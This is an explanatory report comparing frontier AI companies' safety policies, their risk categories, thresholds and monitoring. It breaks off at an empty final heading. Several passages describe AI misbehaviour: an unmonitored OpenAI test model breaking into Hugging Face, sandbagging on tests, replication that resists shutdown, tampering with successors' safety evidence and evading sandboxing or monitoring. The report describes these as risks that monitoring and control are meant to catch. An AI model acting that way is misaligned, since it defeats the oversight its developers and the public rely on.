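# What frontier AI developers' safety policies cover, and how that compares with the law

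## What a developer's safety policy is and which risks it can cover

A frontier AI safety policy is a document in which a company that builds some of the world's most capable AI models ("frontier" models) sets out which severe dangers it watches for in them, how it tests for those dangers, and what it will do if it finds any. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which compares twelve such documents, similarly defines them as policies on how companies identify, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Anthropic calls its document a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, but they all serve the same purpose and can fairly be called safety policies.

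Companies began writing these policies voluntarily, though officials in California and the EU have since written rules that refer to them. Developers have had much freedom to choose which dangers to include, and their choices differ. Meta's list, as of December 2025, includes only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. NVIDIA's also includes manipulation and unlawful discrimination. The significance of an omission depends on how the company uses the list and whether another company document covers the danger.

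### Where the policies came from and who has one

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of such policies in 2023, according to its comparison of them, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first one on September 19, 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a later edition, describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic defined levels of model capability, attached a set of required protections to each (the "AI Safety Levels"), and promised to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the protections were ready. OpenAI followed with its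 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated December 18, 2023, and Google DeepMind had its own policy by August 2024.

The AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 turned safety policies from a practice of three companies into something like an industry norm. Sixteen companies there agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more have joined since. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the companies that have published policies, summarises the pledge as a commitment to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe AI risks. Twelve companies had done so by March 2025, and METR still counted twelve in December 2025.

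A later copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Those eight and the twelve publishers make up all twenty signatories. The French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu had therefore not yet kept their promise, although the list is undated and either may have published since. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed as signatories or publishers, but they may have made comparable promises elsewhere. METR also points readers to an article from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, on how a separate set of Chinese AI Safety Commitments mirrors the Seoul ones, and the article's title names DeepSeek.

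The table below gives the twelve policies with the risk categories in each.

| Developer | Policy | Version and date | Risk categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings; automated R&D in key domains |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, April 15, 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
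| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.0, as of December 2025 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning R&D; misalignment |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | As of December 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | As of December 2025 | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | As of December 2025 | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy, including AI R&D |
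| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | As of December 2025 | CBRN weapons proliferation; offensive cyber operations; automated AI R&D |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | As of December 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; persuasion and manipulation; unlawful discrimination at scale |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | As of December 2025 | Malicious use (malware, child sexual exploitation); harmful outputs (illegal discrimination, insecure code) |
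| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | As of December 2025 | Biological threats; offensive cybersecurity |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | As of December 2025 | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | As of December 2025 | Cyber offence; AI R&D; autonomous replication and adaptation; biological weapons assistance |

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. "AI R&D" and "self-improvement" both refer to models that do the work of AI researchers and so speed up the building of stronger models. A "misaligned" model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

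Some rows are more current than others. Anthropic's comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose latest version was still 3.4 on November 19, 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. OpenAI's comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company told reporters in August 2026 that it was rewriting that document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, still uses the same three categories. The other ten rows follow METR's comparison of December 2025. Some are probably out of date, because Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) counts Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the companies that have published and updated fuller frameworks.

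The risks a policy covers can change within months, so a claim that a company "covers" a risk means little without a version and a date. The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists persuasion and all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks among OpenAI's categories. Version 2 of OpenAI's policy, issued a month later, dropped persuasion and narrowed the weapons category to biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. METR listed cyber operations as a category in version 2.2, but they have no separate row among the four thresholds in version 3.4.

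### How a threshold works

Most of the policies follow the same five steps: name a risk, describe the level of ability at which it becomes serious, test the model, apply safeguards, and decide whether to go ahead. In August and September 2026, OpenAI assessed how capable its model Astra was at cyberattacks. This assessment is a convenient example because the company published dated accounts of it.

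A developer starts by naming a risk and working out a threat model, which is a plausible path from something the model can do to severe harm. OpenAI has chosen three "Tracked Categories", including cybersecurity. METR found that biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are the most common threat models across the twelve policies. Only some developers evaluate whether models can copy themselves across servers, persuade people on a large scale, or deceive their developers.

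Next the developer describes a capability threshold, the level of ability that triggers stronger protection. OpenAI has two. A model is at "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and at "Critical" if it opens a route with no ready precedent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with suitable tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without anyone guiding each step. On METR's reading, nine of the twelve policies have thresholds of some kind, and Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's do not. The nine define their thresholds differently. Meta asks whether its model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, which is hard to meet because a model that gives the same help as a rival's may not qualify. Microsoft prefers verbal descriptions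 on a scale from low to critical because, it says, it wants flexibility, while xAI relies more on benchmark scores.

The developer then tests the model. A model can look weaker than it is if testers give it poor tools or clumsy instructions, so seven of the policies commit developers to drawing out its full capabilities. Testing also takes time, so a developer may have to act on a suspicion. OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, but reached a firm conclusion only on September 1, after further evaluations.

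Safeguards are the measures that lower the risk once a model reaches the threshold, or looks likely to. All twelve policies include measures for deployed models, such as limits on access, and all but Naver's include measures to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model and let whoever holds them run it. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a High model, but already during development for a Critical one. This affected work on Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had begun monitoring every use of Astra with tools, including internal use, and that many Astra workloads remained on pause until staff could move them to better isolated systems. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

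Last, the developer decides whether to continue developing or deploying the model. Nine of the twelve policies contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development. For Astra, OpenAI itself set the threshold, ran the evaluations that placed the model above it, and judged its stronger safeguards adequate for release. It published the system card on September 3. Outsiders can take part in this process, and all twelve policies provide for some internal or external oversight, but nobody has settled what an "acceptable level" of risk would be, as METR noted in its March 2025 edition.

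A model can be rated at different levels for different risks. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's findings that the two models it released in November 2026 were both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but only GPT-6.2 Astra was High in self-improvement. Because the policy sets thresholds separately for each category it lists, a danger outside the list has no threshold, and no test result under the policy can trigger a safeguard against it.

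Anthropic has loosened the mechanism somewhat. Since version 3.0 of its policy (February 2026), it has kept thresholds but separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the industry, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models are safe rather than apply fixed protections at each level, because it does not think it can yet specify the tests or measures that later thresholds will need.

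### Four kinds of risk

The categories in the table vary too much in breadth to compare directly. For example, xAI's "malicious use" covers weapons that Amazon splits into two entries. Sorting the dangers by how the harm happens gives four kinds that are easier to compare.

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with a model's help. The standard example is someone with basic scientific training who uses a model to make a known biological weapon. Developers usually ask about "uplift", meaning how much the model improves that person's chances compared with the tools already available. A model that only repeats textbook information provides very little uplift.

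Unintended behaviour means a model doing something harmful that neither its developer nor its user wanted. Anthropic is concerned that models used heavily inside AI companies could tamper with the training of their successors, or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. The most extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

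Information security is the protection of models, especially their weights, from theft, leakage and tampering. A criminal group that steals the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring or access limits. None of the twelve lists in the table includes theft as a risk category. The policies treat information security as a safeguard attached to other risks, so the categories alone don't show that the policies cover it.

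Social harm arises from ordinary or widespread use, often with no attacker and no malfunction. For example, a lonely person may come to depend on a chatbot for company and drift away from friends, even though the product works as designed. No list in the table includes emotional dependence. The closest entries are Google DeepMind's "harmful manipulation" and those on discrimination in NVIDIA's and Cohere's policies.

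These kinds of risk can overlap. If a model copies its own weights to an outside server without being asked, that is both unintended behaviour and a security failure, because the company has lost the same thing it would have lost in a theft. Some safeguards, such as a network that blocks large outgoing transfers regardless of who started them, work against both the model and a human thief, while others, such as training the model to accept restrictions, do nothing to stop a human intruder.

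Something comparable happened in July 2026, though the target was another company's systems. During a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Cyber capability is one of the categories OpenAI tracks, but people tend to picture a human attacker using the model as a tool, and in this case there was no human attacker. OpenAI responded with a combination of monitoring, alignment work (making models behave as their developers intend) and security measures, and concluded that it needed an approach that goes beyond its current framework.

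Manipulation can be either misuse or a social harm. METR describes "advanced persuasion" as malicious actors using models to sway people, for example in an election, which makes it misuse. If a popular chatbot shifts its users' opinions during normal conversation, the same ability has caused a social harm. Automated AI research is even harder to classify. Anthropic watches for it because it could accelerate progress so much that every other threat develops very quickly, and its recommendations for that one threshold cover hostile users, theft of weights, malicious employees and models with dangerous goals. Matching category names across companies will therefore mislead. It is safer to ask which harm each policy deals with, and who or what would cause it.

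### Where else a risk may appear

Developers also publish other safety documents, and a danger missing from the safety policy may appear in one of them.

A usage policy sets out what customers may and may not do with the product. Anthropic states in its safety policy that catastrophic risks are not its only concern, and that its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts address others. The two policies are also connected, because the safeguards Anthropic recommends against weapons misuse include detecting and acting on breaches of the Usage Policy.

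A behaviour specification describes how the developer wants the model to act. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised on October 29, 2026 around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* compares it to the written constitution that Anthropic uses for its Claude models, and reports that OpenAI admits current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. The Model Spec has its own list of sources of risk, separate from the Tracked Categories. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, that list now consists of manipulation by third parties, harmful instructions from users or developers, and failures that originate with the model. The same update lets users override the rule that a model should control and communicate its side effects. That rule directly concerns unintended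 behaviour, and OpenAI changed it without issuing a new Preparedness Framework.

A system card is a report on one model, usually published at release, with the results of the developer's tests. It can cover much more than the safety policy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on users under 18, on mental health and on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), none of which is a Tracked Category. The part on the Preparedness Framework comes after about fifty pages on alignment and on how well people can monitor the model. Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models at a given time, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it says are not hard commitments.

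These documents differ in how much they constrain a developer. A mental health benchmark in a system card is a public report of how one model performed. Mental health is not a Tracked Category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so a bad score would not cross any of the framework's thresholds, and OpenAI could release the model without breaking the framework's rules on thresholds.

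## The case for limiting a policy to a few catastrophic risks

OpenAI deliberately keeps the list of risks in its Preparedness Framework short. Like most large developers, it thinks a policy that can stop a release should cover only dangers that could kill many people or do comparable economic damage, and the company should handle other harms in other ways.

### What the companies have in common

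The fullest joint statement of this view is the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's starting point is that many developers already use ordinary risk management methods for a broad range of problems. A safety policy adds scrutiny for dangers that those methods may not be able to handle, much as the nuclear and financial industries set some risks apart for exceptional precautions.

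According to the Forum, a danger belongs in a safety policy if it meets four criteria. The model must add to the danger, not just do what a search engine can do about as well. The harm must be severe and widespread, which the Forum takes to mean severe harm to many people or tens of billions of dollars in damage. There must be a credible path to the harm, even if it is unlikely. Finally, the harm must be so sudden or so hard to reverse that a developer may have no time to react once it begins.

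On these grounds the Forum sees a consensus forming around three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour, including acting against human intentions and rapid self-improvement. All six members cover at least two of the three. The Forum also has a political reason for keeping to these areas, which is that different countries generally acknowledge these dangers and international law may already apply to some of them, while people's views of other AI risks may depend more on their culture.

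Anthropic and Google DeepMind share this general reasoning but apply it differently. Anthropic leaves lesser harms to its other policies. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI dropped persuasion under criteria much like the Forum's. The four features rule out many risks, but a company still has to use its judgement to decide which ones to list.

### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI had set out its own selection rule two months before the Forum's report, in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. It treats a capability as a Tracked Category, which it measures in every deployment the framework covers, if the capability creates a risk that passes five tests:

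- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path by which frontier AI leads to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the path leads to harm above a fixed size.
- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using tools such as those available in 2021.
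- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel the harm immediately, or it is bound to follow because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The dollar figure is roughly ten times the Forum's. OpenAI says it set this threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many smaller harms.

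A capability that doesn't meet these criteria can still become a Research Category. OpenAI has five: long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. Some are included because researchers can't yet measure them rigorously. Others do no direct harm but could weaken the protections against tracked dangers. For example, a model that is sandbagging performs differently in tests than in real use, which would make the results for every other category unreliable.

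OpenAI sets thresholds and prepares safeguards for each Tracked Category. For a Research Category, it promises to work on threat models and tests, and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible. A Research Category can also affect a release, but mostly in combination with a tracked risk. For long-range autonomy, a Research Category, OpenAI plans to require a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model reaches High or Critical in any Tracked Category.

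### Meta's method

OpenAI says its five tests were partly inspired by Meta's framework, but Meta organises its own policy around outcomes. Under the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the renamed second version of its Frontier AI Framework, Meta first names a catastrophic outcome. Its staff, with outside experts where appropriate, then work out which threat scenarios could produce that outcome and which abilities would make each scenario possible. For scenarios involving human attackers, Meta distinguishes states from other groups, and skilled attackers from unskilled ones. The threshold depends on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to carrying out a scenario.

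The 2025 version had six such outcomes. The forum post *Meta Frontier AI Framework* quotes one, the automated end-to-end takeover of a company-sized computer network with best-practice protection. An analyst working backwards from that outcome might conclude that a model would need to find a way in, move between machines and avoid detection without a person directing it, all of which a developer can test for.

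This order keeps testers from spending time on abilities that don't lead to dangerous outcomes. But Meta can only work backwards from outcomes that someone has thought of, so it also holds workshops to look for new ones and designs new tests if it finds any. Version 2 added loss of control to a list that already covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Meta also identifies outcomes that may be catastrophic but that it can't yet measure rigorously, a group similar to OpenAI's Research Categories. The Frontier Model Forum recommends working both backwards from disasters and forwards from what models can do.

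### Two dangers put through the tests

OpenAI's framework does not give a score for each test, so the verdicts here come from applying its wording to two cases.

Suppose a model could guide someone with basic scientific training through making a known biological weapon. The path to harm is easy to describe, and OpenAI can measure the ability, at least by proxy, using expert-written evaluations for five stages of creating such a weapon, from the first idea to its release. An attack could kill thousands of people, and nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading. The case therefore depends on whether the danger is net new, which is less clear because states made biological weapons long before language models existed. OpenAI counts an outcome as new if that kind of attacker could not have achieved it before, so the answer depends on how much the model adds. It passes the test if it gives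 a novice an ability once limited to experts, but not if it only repeats a textbook.

Suppose that over ten years AI-generated articles and videos become so common that many people stop believing even accurate reporting. This could plausibly lead to severe harm, because people might ignore official warnings during an epidemic. The danger may also be net new, since nobody could have produced convincing material so cheaply in 2021. Severity is harder to judge, because the deaths might reach thousands over the decade, but it would be difficult to say which of them the loss of trust had caused. Measurement is a bigger problem. Developers can test how convincing a model's writing is, but trust in news also depends on politicians, social media platforms and newspapers, so the test score would not track the harm closely.

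The last test would keep this danger off the list even if better evaluations one day solved the measurement problem. A ten-year decline in trust is not sudden, and publishers, schools and legislators could try many remedies while it was going on. OpenAI requires the harm to be inevitable for lack of feasible remedies, which is very hard to show in advance for any social trend, even if a society that has lost faith in its press would not easily regain it.

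### Why keep the list short

The strongest argument for a narrow policy is that a threshold can stop a release only if staff can find out beforehand whether the model has reached it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which put a number on the likelihood or severity of an outcome. Developers mostly lack the data to estimate those numbers, because frontier AI has no record comparable to the historical failure rates that nuclear engineers can often use. They test capabilities instead, which works best when the test questions resemble steps in an attack, as they do for biological weapons.

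Testing a model before release works much less well for manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU, covers harmful manipulation but says that monitoring a model after release can address many of these risks better than testing it beforehand. That is reasonable for influence operations, where each request may look harmless and the harm comes from what someone does with hundreds of answers.

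Another argument is that safety staff have limited time. OpenAI has to test every covered model in each Tracked Category, and where the automated tests leave doubt, it may bring in outside experts or commission laboratory studies. The Frontier Model Forum argues that ranking risks by severity lets a company match its effort to the severity of each risk. It offers no figures, so it is hard to tell how much effort an extra category would take away from the existing ones. Companies can find more resources when they think a danger is urgent, as OpenAI did when it accepted the extra computing that monitoring Astra required. But the argument still has some force, because computing power is easier to buy than expert time.

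Another argument for limiting a policy to catastrophic risks is that a developer can notice complaints about a chatbot's bad advice and correct it, but can't correct an engineered epidemic that way. OpenAI notes that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but that a new kind of severe harm may need significant safeguards even if it has never happened. This is a good reason to address irreversible harms first, but a weaker reason to exclude other harms permanently.

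Finally, the companies say that they cover other harms elsewhere. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* says that it does not reflect the full range of risks the company assesses or all the evaluations it runs. OpenAI deals with persuasion through its Model Spec, its rules against using its products for political campaigning, and its investigations of misuse. Since October 2026 the Model Spec has also listed human agency as a core value, and CNA reports that models should help users make their own decisions. Laws also cover some of the remaining harms. But readers can check that an omitted harm is covered elsewhere only if the company says where, and SaferAI, a group that rates these policies, found that companies don't explain most exclusions.

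### Whether the method picks the right dangers

A risk has to pass all five of OpenAI's tests, so the measurability test can keep a large danger off the list but can't put a trivial one on it. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Nobody doubts how severe the harm would be, but OpenAI made nuclear and radiological weapons a Research Category rather than a Tracked Category, partly because no one can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information, and partly because of physical obstacles such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. Autonomous replication, in which a model spreads, acquires resources and resists shutdown, is a Research Category because the threat models are not mature enough. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes Tracked Categories as established areas where the company has mature evaluations. The list therefore depends on the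 state of testing as well as on the size of the danger.

A critique on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the purpose of such a framework is to track risks long before they become problems. A company that waits for good tests will tend to be late. OpenAI answers that it invests in the missing tests and may promote a Research Category once that category qualifies. Fortune (2025) reported that several experts commended the clearer risk categories and the stronger emphasis on emerging threats such as autonomous replication, while others raised concerns. OpenAI's answer would be more convincing if the company had promoted a category, but its three Tracked Categories were unchanged nineteen months later.

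Better tests would not help with gradual harms. The definition excludes harm that builds up slowly and that someone could in principle reverse, but a slow harm can still qualify if nobody can undo it. That is why OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, even though one of its definitions of the Critical level involves faster progress sustained over several months. The Frontier Model Forum justifies the emphasis on speed by saying that sudden dangers typically come without adequate warning. Slow ones give more warning, but that is only useful if the people who notice the problem can do something about it, and a teacher who sees that pupils no longer believe anything they read has no control over the models.

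OpenAI replies that many of the problems with persuasion need solutions from society, and that it supports some of these, including state laws on showing where AI-generated content comes from. In its Frontier Governance Framework, however, OpenAI counts election interference and campaigns that undermine democratic processes as systemic risks, so it can put manipulation in a framework when it has a legal reason to. But it describes three tiers of risk for each of the other categories and none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. That supports its claim that it does not yet know how to set a threshold. OpenAI also uses a far lower bar for severe harm in this document than in its Preparedness Framework, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework,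 with its shorter list of risks, "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

A short list can also miss dangers that nobody has identified yet. The companies' main answer is to keep looking, which works only if someone recognises a new danger in time. In the 2023 version of its framework, OpenAI had a workstream for "unknown unknowns", and in version 2 it promises to review its tracked categories periodically. Meta uses its workshops to look for new risks. The Frontier Model Forum suggests studying how people use released models and consulting experts in fields outside the current list, then checking any new danger against the four features.

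OpenAI had already named the danger behind the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. In the cybersecurity part of its 2025 framework, it warned that a model capable of long-range autonomy might get past sandboxing (isolation from outside systems) or monitoring, and so compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, monitoring was not running on the model because the company had underestimated what it could do. A longer list of risks would not have corrected that mistake, though monitoring every model, however capable staff believed it to be, might have.

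OpenAI has since moved towards safeguards of that kind. According to Constantin, its new monitoring checks every token (a word or piece of a word) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its most capable models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes successive layers of protection: isolation during research, close monitoring during internal use, and further safeguards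 after release.

These measures can catch some unlisted dangers, although people still have to decide which behaviour should raise an alarm. They do much less about slow social harms. A monitor for alarming model actions is unlikely to detect a change in public trust that comes from millions of ordinary conversations. OpenAI could address such harms in the rewritten Preparedness Framework, but the posts on its *Safety* news page from October 7 to November 9, 2026 include no new version.

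## The case for covering a wider range of harms

People who want longer lists are mostly concerned with the harms that OpenAI's five tests exclude: those that are small in each instance but very common, that build up over years, or that fall on people who never used the model. NVIDIA and Cohere include some of these in their policies. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, have written a framework for developers in general that goes further. The campaign group SaferAI complains that companies leave most exclusions unexplained. This also supports longer lists, though a company could answer the complaint by explaining its exclusions without covering more harms.

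### How NVIDIA scores a hazard

The chipmaker NVIDIA also releases AI models. In August 2025, it said it was not developing any frontier models, which it defines as models that exceed the most advanced existing ones. In *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) explain how the company would apply its general risk process to such a model. The process starts from principles that NVIDIA derived from human rights and the law, so it covers hazards even if they don't threaten thousands of lives.

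Staff rate a product from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three ratings decides its category. A program that recognises objects gets a 1 if it counts stock in a shop but a 3 if it identifies surgical instruments, because healthcare is a riskier setting. A frontier model starts at 5, because nobody can list everything it can do. It needs a detailed assessment and the approval of an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee. If NVIDIA tests the model for a well-defined use and technically confines it to that use, it can lower the rating to 4, where a business unit leader's approval is enough.

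In the detailed assessment, staff give each hazard a score between 1 and 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency ranges from 1 to 4, and each of the other terms from 0.5 to 2. A hazard scores higher if it lasts longer, arrives faster, or is harder to detect or predict.

The slow loss of trust in news fails OpenAI's tests. If NVIDIA's staff judged it highly probable (4), permanent (2), gradual (0.5), hard to detect (1) and moderately predictable (1), it would score 4 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) = 20. The same harm would score 32 if it struck instantly. NVIDIA therefore discounts slow harms too, but it still scores them, so staff can compare them with other hazards.

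However, the comparison can go badly wrong because the formula has no term for the number of people harmed. A hazard with a very low probability can score at most 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, so an unlikely engineered epidemic would rank below the loss of trust even if it could kill millions. Simkin and colleagues say that the exact size of a single score gives little insight and that comparing scores across models and types of risk is far more useful, but the missing term matters most in those comparisons. The committee partly makes up for this because it must approve any unrestricted frontier model, whatever the individual scores.

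NVIDIA's template for recording an assessment uses disinformation as its example. The initial risk score is 49, and it falls to 5 after engineers block toxic prompts, limit how many requests a user can make and add a hidden watermark to the output. No combination of the listed values gives 49 (the nearest is 48), so the figures are probably only illustrative. A developer would need evidence to show that three fairly simple controls remove nine tenths of the risk.

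### Cohere and business use

Cohere sells language models to businesses, and it chooses which risks to cover accordingly. In its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, Cohere (2025) says that managing AI risk involves protecting models and the systems around them, and also ensuring that its products do not harm "people, communities, organizations, or wider society". The harms it lists could easily arise in an office. For example, a bank's model might summarise loan applications from one ethnic group less favourably than others, or a coding assistant might write software that is easy to hack.

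Cohere's list omits nuclear weapons, radiological weapons and models that copy themselves. When it announced the policy, Cohere (2025) said it focused on "real-world risks" and the needs of enterprise customers. On that view, a bank is much more likely to suffer from insecure code than from a model that escapes onto other servers. But a model sold to respectable businesses can still have dangerous abilities, which an employee or an intruder could use. Cohere also offers private deployments, in which it has no access to the customer's data or computing environment, so it can't monitor them for misuse as OpenAI does with its own models.

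Cohere's policy is broader than OpenAI's on everyday harms and narrower on catastrophic ones. Ranking policies by the number of harms they list would hide this difference. Since neither Cohere nor NVIDIA sets capability thresholds, no test result would automatically stop a release, even for a harm on their lists.

### The Shanghai framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the first version of their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025 and version 2.0 a year later. According to the laboratory's web page, the versions before 2.0 divided risks into four domains by the source of the threat. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders, and loss of control comes from a model's tendency to undermine human control. Accidents come from human error or a model's misjudgement in safety-critical infrastructure. Systemic risks come from a mismatch between AI and existing social,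 economic and institutional arrangements.

Large US developers have categories for the first two domains but not for the others. Suppose an AI system that helps run a power grid misreads a sensor and shuts down a healthy line, which overloads the lines around it and blacks out a region. This clearly counts as an accident under the Shanghai framework. It doesn't fit Meta's categories of chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, because nobody attacked the grid and the system wasn't resisting its operators. It also falls outside Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1, which groups weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation under misuse and has a separate section on machine learning research and misalignment.

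The systemic domain differs even more from the US lists because it covers risks that go beyond what any individual model can do. For example, if AI-written lawsuits reached the courts faster than judges could read them, the problem would be serious even though each model might have passed every test before release.

The framework sets limits for a narrower range of harms. It uses "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), the red lines in version 2.0 include cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control. The paper mentions none for accidents or systemic risks. The laboratory's testing is similarly narrow. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in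 Practice* (2025) covers seven areas, including self-replication and deception, but has no test for accidents in infrastructure. Only collusion, in which AI agents cooperate in fraud, comes close to a systemic risk. A later edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), added 17 difficult scenarios for autonomous cyberattacks. Researchers have made the most progress on the risks that US companies also track.

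Concordia AI wrote the open-weight framework with Z.AI, the Chinese developer formerly known as Zhipu AI, which had signed the Seoul commitments without publishing a policy. The framework covers only misuse and accidents involving models whose weights anyone can download. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control and systemic risks because they see no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes them worse, and promise to add them if such evidence appears. So even people who favour a broad framework will narrow it when they ask how much a particular decision, such as releasing weights, adds to a risk. The framework reads as guidance, so it is unclear whether Z.AI has now kept its Seoul commitment to publish a policy.

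### How researchers divide the risks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the most authoritative attempt to describe the whole field. More than 100 experts contributed, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It has three categories:

- Malicious use: criminal uses of AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks.
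- Malfunctions: poor reliability and loss of control.
- Systemic risks: effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

None of the twelve company policies includes the entry on job losses. None has a general category for unreliable answers either, though Cohere's policy includes insecure code, which is one example of the problem. The meaning of "systemic" also varies by source. Here it means effects on work and autonomy, in the Shanghai framework it means a mismatch with institutions, and in EU law it covers large-scale dangers from the most capable models, including weapons.

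The report only partly supports the case for covering a wider range of harms. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. Bengio and colleagues dropped these to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and to complement the work of a UN scientific panel. Discrimination, one of NVIDIA's four frontier hazards, is therefore no longer among the report's main topics. The report also makes no policy recommendations, so it sets no standard that a company with a shorter list of risks would fail to meet.

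*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, published in November 2026, maps several existing frameworks onto five types of impact: crime and misuse, damage to information, failures of critical systems, social and structural change, and catastrophe. It ranks the first three as the most pressing now. It recommends continued assessment of the other two, because social and structural harms accumulate over time and catastrophic ones could be severe. That is a reasonable way to see the disagreement over which harms to cover, since the two sides are partly answering different questions, namely which harms are most pressing now and which would be worst.

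### Why cover more

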